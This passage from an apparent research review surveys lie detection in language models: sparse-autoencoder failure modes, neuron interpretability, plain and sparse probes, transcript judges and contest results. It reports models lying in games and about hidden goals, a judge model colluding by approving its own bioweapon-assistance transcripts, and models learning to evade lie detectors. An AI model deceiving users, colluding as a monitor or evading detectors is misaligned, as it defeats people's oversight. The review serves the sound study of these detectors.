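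Given these limits, finding nothing suspicious in a graph should reassure a checker only slightly. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an answer has a hidden cause, and tracing would reveal such a cause a quarter of the time. If tracing finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.2 × 0.75 / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8), or about 16%.

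## Errors in sparse features and in their labels

When a check finds nothing suspicious, the model may be honest, or the sparse features may have missed the evidence. A check can also raise a false alarm, when the features point to a conflict that isn't in the model. Either error can come from the feature dictionary or from the labels people use to interpret it.

### What reconstruction error can hide

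An autoencoder learns to keep its total error low, so it best reproduces whatever makes up most of the activation. Suppose a model's representation that its own statement is false accounts for 1% of an activation's squared length. An autoencoder that reproduces 90% of the activation could lose it entirely. No feature would then respond to that representation, so the check would miss the lie.

Real errors can be much larger than 10%. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) trained small autoencoders, with 4,096 features each, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The standard version captured 54% of the variance in the activations with about 20 active features per token, and 70% with 160.

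Reconstruction error can cause false alarms too. If a model is writing dialogue for a flat-earther, the dictionary might capture that the character's claim is false but lose the signal that the text is fiction. The check would then wrongly flag the dialogue as a lie.

An autoencoder's quality is often measured by the average rise in the model's prediction loss, which can be small even if many features are missing. Bushnaq (2024) argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that an autoencoder could capture only half, or even a tenth, of a model's features and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit. A feature for concealment would probably be active on very little text, so losing it would barely affect the average.

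### Certifying a reconstruction

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, developed a mathematical certificate for reconstructions. They replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction and let the rest of the model run as usual. The altered model's results then give an upper limit on the original model's expected loss:

R(M) ≤ R(h) + ε + Δη

R(M) is the original model's loss in predicting the next token, measured in bits, and R(h) is the altered model's loss. ε is the average change in loss that the reconstruction causes. The altered model may use only features that were active in an earlier sample of text, and η is the share of new texts that need other features. Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. The full certificate also adds a margin because researchers estimate these quantities from a limited sample.

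For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the limit without that margin is 6.21 + 0.92 + 16.97 × 0.003, or about 7.2 bits. The certificate counts as informative if the limit is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits for this model.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal got informative certificates for one layer each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They then tested eight layers of the Llama model:

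| Layer | Limit with unlimited data (bits) | Informative? | Altered model picks the same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26.29 | No | 1% |
| 8 | 25.24 | No | 0% |
| 12 | 19.32 | No | 15% |
| 16 | 17.05 | No | 18% |
| 20 | 12.52 | Yes | 36% |
| 24 | 10.72 | Yes | 47% |
| 28 | 10.55 | Yes | 50% |
| 30 | 7.17 | Yes | 67% |

Four of the eight layers cannot pass, no matter how much data the researchers collect. Reconstructions were less accurate at early layers, and later layers amplified the errors. The difference between layers was much smaller in GPT-2 Small, so this pattern doesn't hold for every model.

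The standard for passing is low. Layer 20 passes even though its reconstruction changes the model's most likely next token 64% of the time. The certificate is also about average loss on web text, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that it doesn't cover what individual features mean or cause. A check could therefore miss a lie even at a layer that passes.

A failed certificate is more useful, because it serves as a warning. In the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, Long and colleagues found the largest difference between truthful and deceptive instructions at layer 16, so the layers most useful for checking may be among the hardest to certify. But the failures at early layers may reflect the test as much as the autoencoders. At layers 4 and 8, the altered model's loss was above 15 bits, not far from that of uniform guessing. The framework keeps a fixed number of the largest features even if the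 autoencoder was trained with a different rule, which might explain some of the high loss.

### General features that miss specific cases

A feature can fail to activate where its label applies even if the reconstruction is perfect. One cause is absorption, which Chanin and colleagues studied in *A is for Absorption* (2024). *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) illustrates it with a general feature for mathematics and a narrower one for algebra.

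All algebra is mathematics, so a text about algebra should activate both features. Suppose the two concepts are perpendicular directions m and a, each of length 1, and the text's activation is m + a. Using both features at strength 1 rebuilds it exactly, with a total strength of 2. But if the algebra feature points along m + a, still with length 1, it can rebuild the activation by itself at a strength of √2 (about 1.41). The sparsity rule favors this because it lowers both the number of active features and their total strength. The mathematics feature then stays inactive on algebra, though the reconstruction error is still zero.

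Suppose a check relies on a feature that is active on false statements about history and chemistry. If the dictionary also has a narrow feature for wrong claims about capital cities, the general feature may not activate on "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and the check would miss the lie. A check that requires a feature for accurate statements to be active on every honest answer could raise a false alarm for the same reason. A known-entity feature could also be inactive on a very famous name that has its own feature, and a checker who saw this might believe the model when it falsely denies knowing the name.

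Splitting is a related problem, in which one general feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger one. This does little harm if the checker finds all the narrower features, but a checker that watches only one will miss the cases the others cover.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues tried to reduce absorption by replacing 30% of the tokens in the training text with "...", which makes concepts occur together less predictably. On Gemma 2 2B, with 20 active features per token, this raised an absorption score (100 means no absorption) from 90.8 to 94.6. With 80 or 160 active features, the score was already about 99 and fell slightly. So the method mainly helps very sparse autoencoders, and it doesn't remove the problem.

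### Weak responses to similar text

Researchers normally label a feature from text that activates it, which can't show how often it stays inactive on text of the same kind. Tian and colleagues measured this directly:

1. Collect 15 short passages that activate a feature.
2. Show them to GPT-4.1-mini, without any label, and have it write ten new passages with the same property.
3. Run the new passages through the model and record the share that activate the feature. This share is the feature's sensitivity.

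They applied this to a Gemma Scope autoencoder with a million features, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features they measured did well. But of 1,347 features with very good interpretability scores, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth.

To check whether the new passages were poor imitations, people compared them with the originals without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it, so the failures were usually due to the features.

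A feature with a sensitivity of 0.5 would miss about half the cases it should detect. If it responded to only one way of phrasing a false denial, a small change of wording could prevent detection.

The results may also be too favourable for the features a checker cares about. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 features but could test only 2,061. They excluded features that were active on too little text or that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. A feature specific to concealment would probably be rare and depend on a long context, so it could fail both requirements.

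Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity across several designs. This makes it hard to fix missing features by training a bigger autoencoder, because the extra features may be less reliable.

### Dictionaries that depend on the training run

Two autoencoders can also learn different features from the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting values. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds.

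A check that finds nothing with one dictionary might therefore find something with another. Repeating the check with dictionaries trained from several seeds would reduce the risk of a miss, but it would also increase the risk of a false alarm if the checker accepts a warning from any of them. A signal that appears with every seed is better evidence that the model has the corresponding representation, though the feature's label could still be wrong.

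Changing the dictionary's size causes a similar problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries contain some information that smaller ones miss, but also features that combine simpler ones. For example, a feature for Einstein could break down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. No size is clearly right, yet the choice partly determines whether a checker sees "Canberra" or only "Australia" and "capital cities", and so whether the check misses a lie.

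Researchers often use an autoencoder trained on a base model to read its chat version, as Ferrando and colleagues did, which can also cause errors. It can work for a skill the base model already has, such as recognising names, but a base model has no user to withhold an answer from. If chat training creates a new representation for withholding answers, the autoencoder may leave it in the reconstruction error, and the check would miss it. Chat training could also give an old direction a new role, so that its original label leads to false alarms.

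### Transcoders that copy only the output

A transcoder has most of these problems, and it can also match a layer's output using a different mechanism, as a cross-layer transcoder did in the LessWrong toy model. For example, a layer might produce "Canberra" by combining "Australia" with "capital cities", while its transcoder learns one feature for the whole phrase "capital of Australia". On ordinary text, the layer and the transcoder would give nearly the same output.

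If the model's explanation were that it had combined the country with the idea of a capital, a graph built from this transcoder would wrongly count as evidence against it. Conversely, the model might use a shortcut while the transcoder represents the sensible steps described in the explanation, so the check would accept a false explanation. A low output error doesn't rule out either case, so interventions on the original model are most useful on prompts where the two mechanisms should give different answers.

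### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

Labels need their own test, because a convincing label doesn't show that the model uses the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with randomised weights, which had learned nothing about language or the world. In many settings, these autoencoders got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of autoencoders for trained models.

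A likely explanation is that a random network still passes along information about which tokens it received. An autoencoder can find a feature for the word "capital" in this information, and a language model can give the feature a label that accurately describes the text. But the network has no knowledge that the feature could reveal.

The causal tests in earlier studies are still evidence that some features from trained models matter, but given this finding, a high average interpretability score is not. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with randomised networks and measuring how abstract the features are.

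*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to a 2009 experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and apparently found brain activity related to the people's emotions. The result came from running many statistical tests without correcting for their number. According to the paper, probes and even causal methods can also produce plausible explanations of random networks.

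A search for lie features in a dictionary can select features by chance. If a checker compares 16,000 features between honest and dishonest replies at the usual 5% significance level, about 800 will pass even if none is related to lying. These features could easily cause false alarms unless the checker tests them on new examples.

### Deception features in a game of lying

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether features labelled as deception activate when a model lies. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret factions, and gave the model a transcript of the first five rounds. They told it that it was the Fascist Leader, who wins by being elected president, and that it should play ruthlessly and care only about winning. In the sixth round, two players asked it directly whether it was a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules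 forbade lying, but nobody enforced them and the new president could pardon offenders.

All 38 models the researchers tested lied at least once. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, lying in two of ten trials. To check whether the political theme was responsible, the researchers also ran a version about snails and slugs. All six models they tested on it lied at least once.

They then looked at Gemma Scope features while a Gemma 2 model lied. Features with the following labels were inactive in most of the examples:

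- deception and betrayal
- falsehoods in political speech
- deception and manipulation
- misinformation in news contexts

Only a feature labelled as secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The paper doesn't report how often each feature was active, so this is more of an observation than a measured detection rate. The secrecy feature may also respond to the game itself, since the prompt repeatedly mentions secret roles whether or not the model lies.

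In another experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 features related to deception. They turned features down to the tool's minimum of −1 and some up to its maximum of +1. None of these changes stopped the model, which was playing the leader of the slugs, from claiming to be a snail. As a comparison, they turned down features related to bananas, and the model stopped mentioning bananas, which shows that the tool could suppress a topic.

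One plausible reason is that the labels describe topics. A feature can get the label "deception and betrayal" because it is active on stories about people who deceive each other. A model can falsely say it is a Liberal without writing about deception. A check that relied on such a feature would miss this lie and might raise a false alarm on an honest news report about fraud.

As with the entity features, failed steering doesn't rule out using these features for detection. The model's lie could also depend on many features at once or on directions that the dictionary doesn't contain. The researchers leave open whether the fault lies in the labels or in the decomposition.

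They got a more positive result when they ignored the labels. They gave a compressed version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted its replies into those that carried out the trade, those that found the trade but didn't carry it out, and the rest, which they counted as refusals. They compared the average strength of each feature in the replies that carried out the trade and in the refusals. When they plotted the features as a whole, these two groups formed visibly separate clusters, for both an 8B and a 70B autoencoder.

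The paper describes this as separating deceptive from compliant replies, which is too strong, because a model can carry out an illegal trade without lying about it. The features that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns", so they may reflect only whether the reply was about making a trade. The evidence also consists of plots and averages rather than a detector's accuracy on new prompts. The result suggests that unlabelled features can be used to tell what kind of reply a model is giving, but it isn't evidence that they can be used to detect lies.

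DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They ran between two and 30 trials per model, too few for meaningful error bars, and lost some records when a hosting service closed. Some smaller models misunderstood their role, which makes it hard to tell their lies from confusion. The models were also told to win at all costs, so their lies are unlike those of a model that deceives a user on its own initiative. Even so, the study is a good reason not to choose features for a lie detector by searching their labels for "deception".

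### The case for reading ordinary neurons

If researchers could interpret a model's neurons directly, they wouldn't need to train a dictionary. There would be no reconstruction error, and the results wouldn't depend on a random seed or dictionary size. In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued that the usual objection, that many neurons respond to unrelated things, is much weaker than most of the field had assumed.

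In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata challenges some of the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata and a colleague had found the circuit used to introduce the idea, in which a vision model's car feature seemed to spread across dog neurons. Cammarata now considers this a misreading, because nothing later in the network recovers the car from that combination of neurons.

According to the essay, many of a neuron's seemingly unrelated responses developed gradually. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Someone who saw only the first and last stages might think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

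In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata looked separately at neurons' strong positive and strong negative values. About 90% of these had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata treats the figures as rough because they depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what qualifies as one job.

In a companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made more precise measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its MLP networks (the "experts"). When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in each token's selected experts to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

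They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would respond strongly to a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that was possible to repair.
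- A model used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Neurons can also produce compact circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They kept a small circuit and set everything outside it to its average value. With m for the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs, they calculated

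faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing kept) / (m of the full model − m with nothing kept)

A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to 1. With an older method of choosing the circuit, circuits of autoencoder features still needed somewhat fewer units than circuits of neurons, but a newer method eliminated this difference.

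Arora and colleagues think earlier comparisons made neurons look worse by using the MLP layer's output. That output already mixes the neurons' values together, and circuits built from it need about 100 times as many units. They also found neurons for the intermediate steps in questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and could change the model's answer by steering them.

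Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on both a question about a password-cracking tool and a question about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for John the apostle. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses neurons in audits.

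### The case for learned features

Even if each neuron is readable, there may be too many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, an average of roughly 4,600 in each of the largest model's 62 layers. The Qwen-Scope autoencoders describe each token with 50 or 100 features per layer, though the comparison isn't equal because their reconstructions may lose more accuracy.

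inneratom-ai also questions how far Goodfire's measurement generalizes. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that is always active. If that expert is counted, their model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sent similar tokens to the same expert. inneratom-ai hasn't yet repeated that test on the model Goodfire used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that it is also unknown whether the results apply to leading companies' unpublished models, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

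A more basic reason to keep learned features is that the truth directions researchers have found are mostly in the residual stream, where there is no reason to expect individual numbers to mean anything. Neurons show what each MLP layer adds to the stream, but not what attention adds or what the total represents. A feature could also be spread across many neurons even if superposition were wrong. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of features at right angles to each other that don't line up with the neurons. Reading such a feature would still take a probe or a dictionary.

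The measurements of neurons also don't yet test what a lie detector needs. It is fairly easy to predict which passages a neuron responds to when the other passages are random text. A checker has to distinguish a lie from an honest statement on the same subject, and a neuron with an accurate description might respond equally to both. Like descriptions of sparse features, descriptions of neurons can also leave out what matters. An automated description of when the neuron that adds "John" activates doesn't mention the name, so a checker who searched the descriptions for "John" would miss that neuron.

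## Sparse features compared with plain probes and transcript readers

A lie detector can work without neurons or sparse features. A plain probe takes the whole activation as input, so it has no reconstruction error and no dictionary that could miss a concept. A transcript reader, usually another language model, doesn't use activations. Training a sparse autoencoder for lie detection is worthwhile only if it enables something these simpler methods can't do.

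Sparse features might make the information in an activation easier for a probe to learn, though they can't add to it, because the encoder computes them from that activation. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so a probe trained on 50 lies and 50 honest statements could separate the two groups perfectly with many different sets of weights, including some that rely on accidents of wording. A probe limited to 16 features has far fewer ways to separate them. If one of those features responds to false statements in general, the probe should rely on it and also work on new kinds of lie.

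### Classification under difficult conditions

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline came from the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They used Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope autoencoders and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. For each sparse probe, they picked the features whose average strengths differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five kinds of plain probe, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

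When many probes are compared, one can look best by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the best method for each task on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They did this once with only the plain probes and once with the sparse probes added. The change in test score measures how much a practitioner would gain from also having sparse features.

When training data was plentiful and balanced, the sparse probes won the selection on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers then tried four harder conditions:

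- Scarce data, with as few as two training examples.
- Imbalance, with one class making up as little as 5% of the examples.
- Label noise, with up to half of the training labels flipped.
- Shifted data, where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language.

Averaged over the tasks, logistic regression on the full activations did better than the sparse probe in all four.

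The feature labels help explain the failures on shifted data. To detect the phrase "living room", the sparse probe used eight features, including one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. When the researchers had a language model rank the features by relevance and kept only the top one, the AUROC on shifted data rose by 0.024, and on another task it rose by 0.052. So the sparse probe had learned accidental patterns too, which the limit on features was supposed to prevent.

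In a forum post about the study, Kantamneni and Engels describe several early results that favored sparse features until they built a stronger comparison. For example, when both kinds of probe used only the last token, sparse probes beat plain probes on 2.2% of datasets. Letting only the sparse probes combine features from every token raised that figure to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the plain probes could use every token too.

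### Harmful requests behind new jailbreaks

A lie detector has to recognise lies unlike the ones in its training data. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this kind of generalization by training probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to make a model comply. In others, the user quoted a harmful request but asked only for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. The test set drew on different sources and included new jailbreaks and new innocent instructions.

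The plain probe was almost perfect even on the new data. The best single sparse feature did worse, though training the autoencoder further on the chat model's own replies narrowed the gap. Probes with five or more features did almost as well as the plain probe. The sparse probes also lost more accuracy on the new data than the plain probe did, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information, since a plain probe did slightly worse on reconstructed activations than on the originals.

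After this and several other disappointing results, including attempts at unlearning and steering, the team lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders. It still expected them to be helpful for debugging.

In the discussion under the post, Marks, one of the researchers behind Liars' Bench, objected to the team's interpretation. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that generalize better. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers work better on new data when they depend on only a few understandable concepts. If they don't, that is a finding about interpretability in general, and the autoencoder may still have worked as intended. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, replied that the size of the gap suggested the autoencoders hadn't found the right concepts, and that a tool should do well on tasks people care about.

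Marks's objection is a good reason not to use this test to measure how well autoencoders decompose activations. But someone choosing a lie detector would still pick the plain probe. The team also mentions work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which plain probes detected deceptive behaviour better than sparse ones.

### Plain and sparse probes on lies

Moustafa and colleagues compared plain and sparse probes for detecting lies. They trained seven kinds of probe on layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B, each in a plain version that used the full activations and a sparse version that used 131,072 Gemma Scope features. Six kinds were trained on examples from outside the test sets, including fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The seventh was trained on half of each test set and scored on the other half, to show how well a probe could do with examples of the same lies. The table gives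 the AUROC of the plain version first, then the sparse version.

| Liars' Bench set | What the lie is about | Average of all seven | Average of the six trained elsewhere | Trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | What the model is, such as a human | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.62 / 0.63 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Gender secret | Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.47 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
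| Harm-pressure choice | The answer to a hazardous question | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Whether it knows a hazardous answer | 0.46 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.36 | 0.79 / 0.76 |

The sparse features changed the results only a little, mostly for the worse. They preserved nearly all the information that the probes in the last column used. But without examples of the same kind of lie, both versions scored near or below chance on three of the four sets.

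This is weaker evidence about a model's own lies than it seems. Liars' Bench collected its lies from four models, and Gemma 2 27B isn't one of them, so it was presumably processing other models' transcripts. In that case, its activations could reflect how it interpreted the text but not what the lying model believed. The autoencoder was also made for the base model. Gemma 3 27B would allow a better test, because it is one of the four models and Gemma Scope 2 includes autoencoders for its chat version.

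Moustafa and colleagues also trained plain probes on Mistral Small 3.1, which wrote some of the benchmark's lies itself. On the set about hazardous knowledge, logistic regression scored 0.14 at an early layer and 0.13 at a later one, so it consistently ranked honest answers above lies. A probe trained on that set scored about 0.95. Reversing the ranking at the later layer would raise its score from 0.13 to 0.87, but a checker would need examples of these lies to know that the ranking was backwards.

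The researchers suggest that the model represents a false denial of hazardous knowledge in the opposite way to a direct fabrication. A simpler possibility is that a probe trained on fabrications learns to treat confident claims, but not denials, as suspicious. It would then rank this set backwards whatever the model believes. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B, in its version of the same set, denied knowing the answer in 125 of 139 lies but only 135 of 2,000 honest replies. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge therefore gives an AUROC of 0.916, without using activations.

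### Detectors that read the transcript

Cadenza Labs ran the contest that EleutherAI entered, and nineteen teams submitted detectors in July 2026. In the black-box track, detectors could read the conversation, question the suspect model and use a smaller judge model, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the white-box track, they could also use the suspect's activations and output probabilities. Cadenza Labs based the final ranking in *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) on average AUROC across test sets that the teams hadn't seen.

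EleutherAI built its black-box detector from four short tasks for the judge:

1. Answer the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply.
2. Rewrite the reply as a list of factual claims, without judging them.
3. Decide whether the reply is honest or deceptive.
4. Decide again with the two options in the opposite order, to cancel any preference for one position.

This detector averaged 0.926 on the public validation data. EleutherAI's white-box detector averaged 0.945 using mostly the same method, with an added step in which the suspect model judged its own conversation as if someone else had written it. It also used one plain probe, but only when the conversation included tool use and the judge had found no claims to check. The difference of 0.019 is therefore a poor measure of what activations add. Another team, SAIN, overtook EleutherAI in both tracks on the last day, scoring about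 0.95 in the black-box track and 0.97 in the white-box track.

The plain probes were unreliable on their own. One baseline probe from the organisers averaged 0.644. EleutherAI later ran five probes on its larger collection of lies, and for at least one kind of lie, each probe ranked the lies below honest responses. It suspects that probes pick up real signals of lying in particular settings, but that those signals play a different role in others.

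Black-box detectors had an advantage because many of the lies were about ordinary facts. The organisers' baseline judge scored 0.961 on one of the two validation sets, though it was close to guessing on the other. A judge's knowledge can help even when the reply contains no facts. EleutherAI tested 120 identical apologies and could predict which were lies, with an AUROC of about 0.82, from whether the judge, Qwen 3.5 9B, could answer the trivia question itself. No clear signal remained when EleutherAI compared only questions the judge could answer, or only questions it couldn't.

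The final test was harder. Al Zami and colleagues compared the 30 published white-box entries on eight of the ten test sets. The best entry, which had the suspect model judge its own transcript, averaged 0.868. No entry scored above 0.610 on one set, based on the social deduction game Blood on the Clocktower. Their own plain probe, trained on pairs of honest and deceptive statements, averaged 0.784, which would have placed it fifth.

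That is a respectable result for such a simple method, and it could mean that the validation data made plain probes look worse than they are. But the ranking may also be unfair to other white-box entries. Small sets of added weights made many of the suspect models lie, and it is unclear whether the official runs applied those weights when recording the Qwen models' activations.

Detectors trained to judge conversations have trouble with unfamiliar lies too. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in August 2026 collected lies from open-weight models in 12 settings and trained the same models to answer whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies used in training, but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Larger models often did better with only a prompt and no special training.

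### When the transcript holds no evidence

FAR.AI's Deception Team argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that transcript readers can't be enough. The text may hold no evidence, as with the team's model that hides its habit of using the word "incidentally", and the reader may be untrustworthy. The team trained another model that judged the safety of almost all transcripts accurately, but always approved its own transcripts that gave help with biological weapons. It recognised its own writing without being told who wrote the transcript. A plain probe can't collude in this way because it has no goals.

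At first, tests on lies that researchers had trained into models didn't support the use of internal detectors. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on 31 open-weight models. When a prompt told the model to lie, every detector worked better on more capable models. But on their 13 model organisms, which had been trained to lie, only a judge that read the reasoning trace remained strong. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared, was 0.82. That score partly reflects how the researchers chose the models, because they had verified each hidden belief by finding it in the reasoning.

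FAR.AI has since reported much better results in the same kind of setting. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts in which the text alone shows whether the final reply is false, for example because it contradicts an earlier tool result. They used these to train a probe that is a small transformer and reads six layers at once, across all tokens of the last exchange. At test time, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's score for the answer "Yes" with its score for "No". This comparison removes any effect that the rest of the conversation has equally on both scores.

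They then tested the probe on two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so the same denial is a lie from that model and honest from the other. With the reasoning removed, the probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. At one threshold, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

The probe could have been responding to other differences between the two models, but another test makes this less likely. Within a single model, the probe distinguished transcripts about the model's true hidden goal from transcripts about other goals, with an AUROC of up to 0.997. The probe may have been detecting a familiar goal, although nothing in its training directly rewarded that. The study is good evidence that activations can reveal a lie that the text can't, but the improvement came from more varied training data and a more powerful probe,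 without any sparse features.

Al Zami and colleagues had an AI assistant, Claude Opus, write 60 questions that a large model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They placed the same denial of knowledge after every question. Then, within one model, they subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. This gave them a direction for knowing the answer without using any lies that a model had chosen to tell.

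They tested this direction on 190 replies from Llama 3.3 70B that consisted only of "I do not know the answer." The direction separated the 78 lies from the 112 honest replies with an AUROC of 0.793. However, the top 2.5% of 1,000 random directions also scored above 0.733. The lies and the honest replies followed different questions, and almost any direction picks up some difference in topic. The direction beat the equivalent threshold more clearly on Mistral (0.840 against 0.755), only just on Qwen, and not at all on Gemma, where there were few lies to test. Tests of sparse lie features also need a comparison with random directions, since a comparison with 0.5 alone would have made all of these results look stronger.

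Cundy and Gleave warn in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) that a model trained against a detector can learn to evade it rather than become truthful, so any of these signals may weaken under such training. The Deception Team expects internal signals to remain more reliable than text in ordinary reinforcement learning, because suppressing existing representations tends to make a model less capable. A later FAR.AI study, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), used a detector to send suspicious answers to more careful human reviewers during training. Undetected deception fell from 34% in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. The method was unreliable when the detector's training data differed from the data used to train the model.

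### How many alarms are real

A detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms, because lies may be rare. Suppose that 1% of a model's statements are lies, and a detector catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 5% of honest statements. The share of alarms that are real is

P(lie | alarm) = (0.70 × 0.01) / (0.70 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.12

Out of 10,000 statements, 100 are lies. The detector flags 70 of them, along with 495 of the 9,900 honest statements, so a person reviewing the flagged statements would find about seven honest ones for every lie.

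The same calculation works for published detectors if their error rates stay the same in use. Al Zami and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each set. The best of their six detectors then caught 47% of the lies on Llama, 43% on Gemma, 23% on Mistral and 3% on Qwen.

| Detector | Lies caught | Honest statements flagged | Real alarms if 1% are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
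| Invented example | 70% | 5% | 12% |
| Al Zami and colleagues, best on Llama | 47% | 1% | 32% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, hidden-goal denials | 94% | 3% | 24% |

The detector that catches twice as many lies has the smaller share of real alarms, because it flags three times as many honest statements.

Error rates are unlikely to stay the same across settings, though. Al Zami and colleagues had a plain probe that usually scored Llama's lies about hazardous knowledge higher than the honest answers in the same set, with an AUROC of 0.936. But when they set its threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, it caught none of the 139 lies. A checker therefore needs honest examples from the setting where the detector will run.

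Running a second detector on the alarms would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. With the error rates from the invented example, it would flag 49 of the 70 lies and about 25 of the 495 honest statements, so two-thirds of the remaining alarms would be real. If the first detector is a plain probe, a sparse probe at the same layer is a poor choice for the second, because both read the same activation and will probably make many of the same mistakes. A transcript reader uses different evidence and is more likely to catch those mistakes.

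### Finding and explaining signals

Sparse features have been more useful for finding out what a detector has learned. While preparing its test of harmful requests, Google DeepMind's team noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless examples seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless data included questions, but the harmful examples were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team corrected this and similar differences before training any probes, so sparse features probably contributed to the plain probe's better results.

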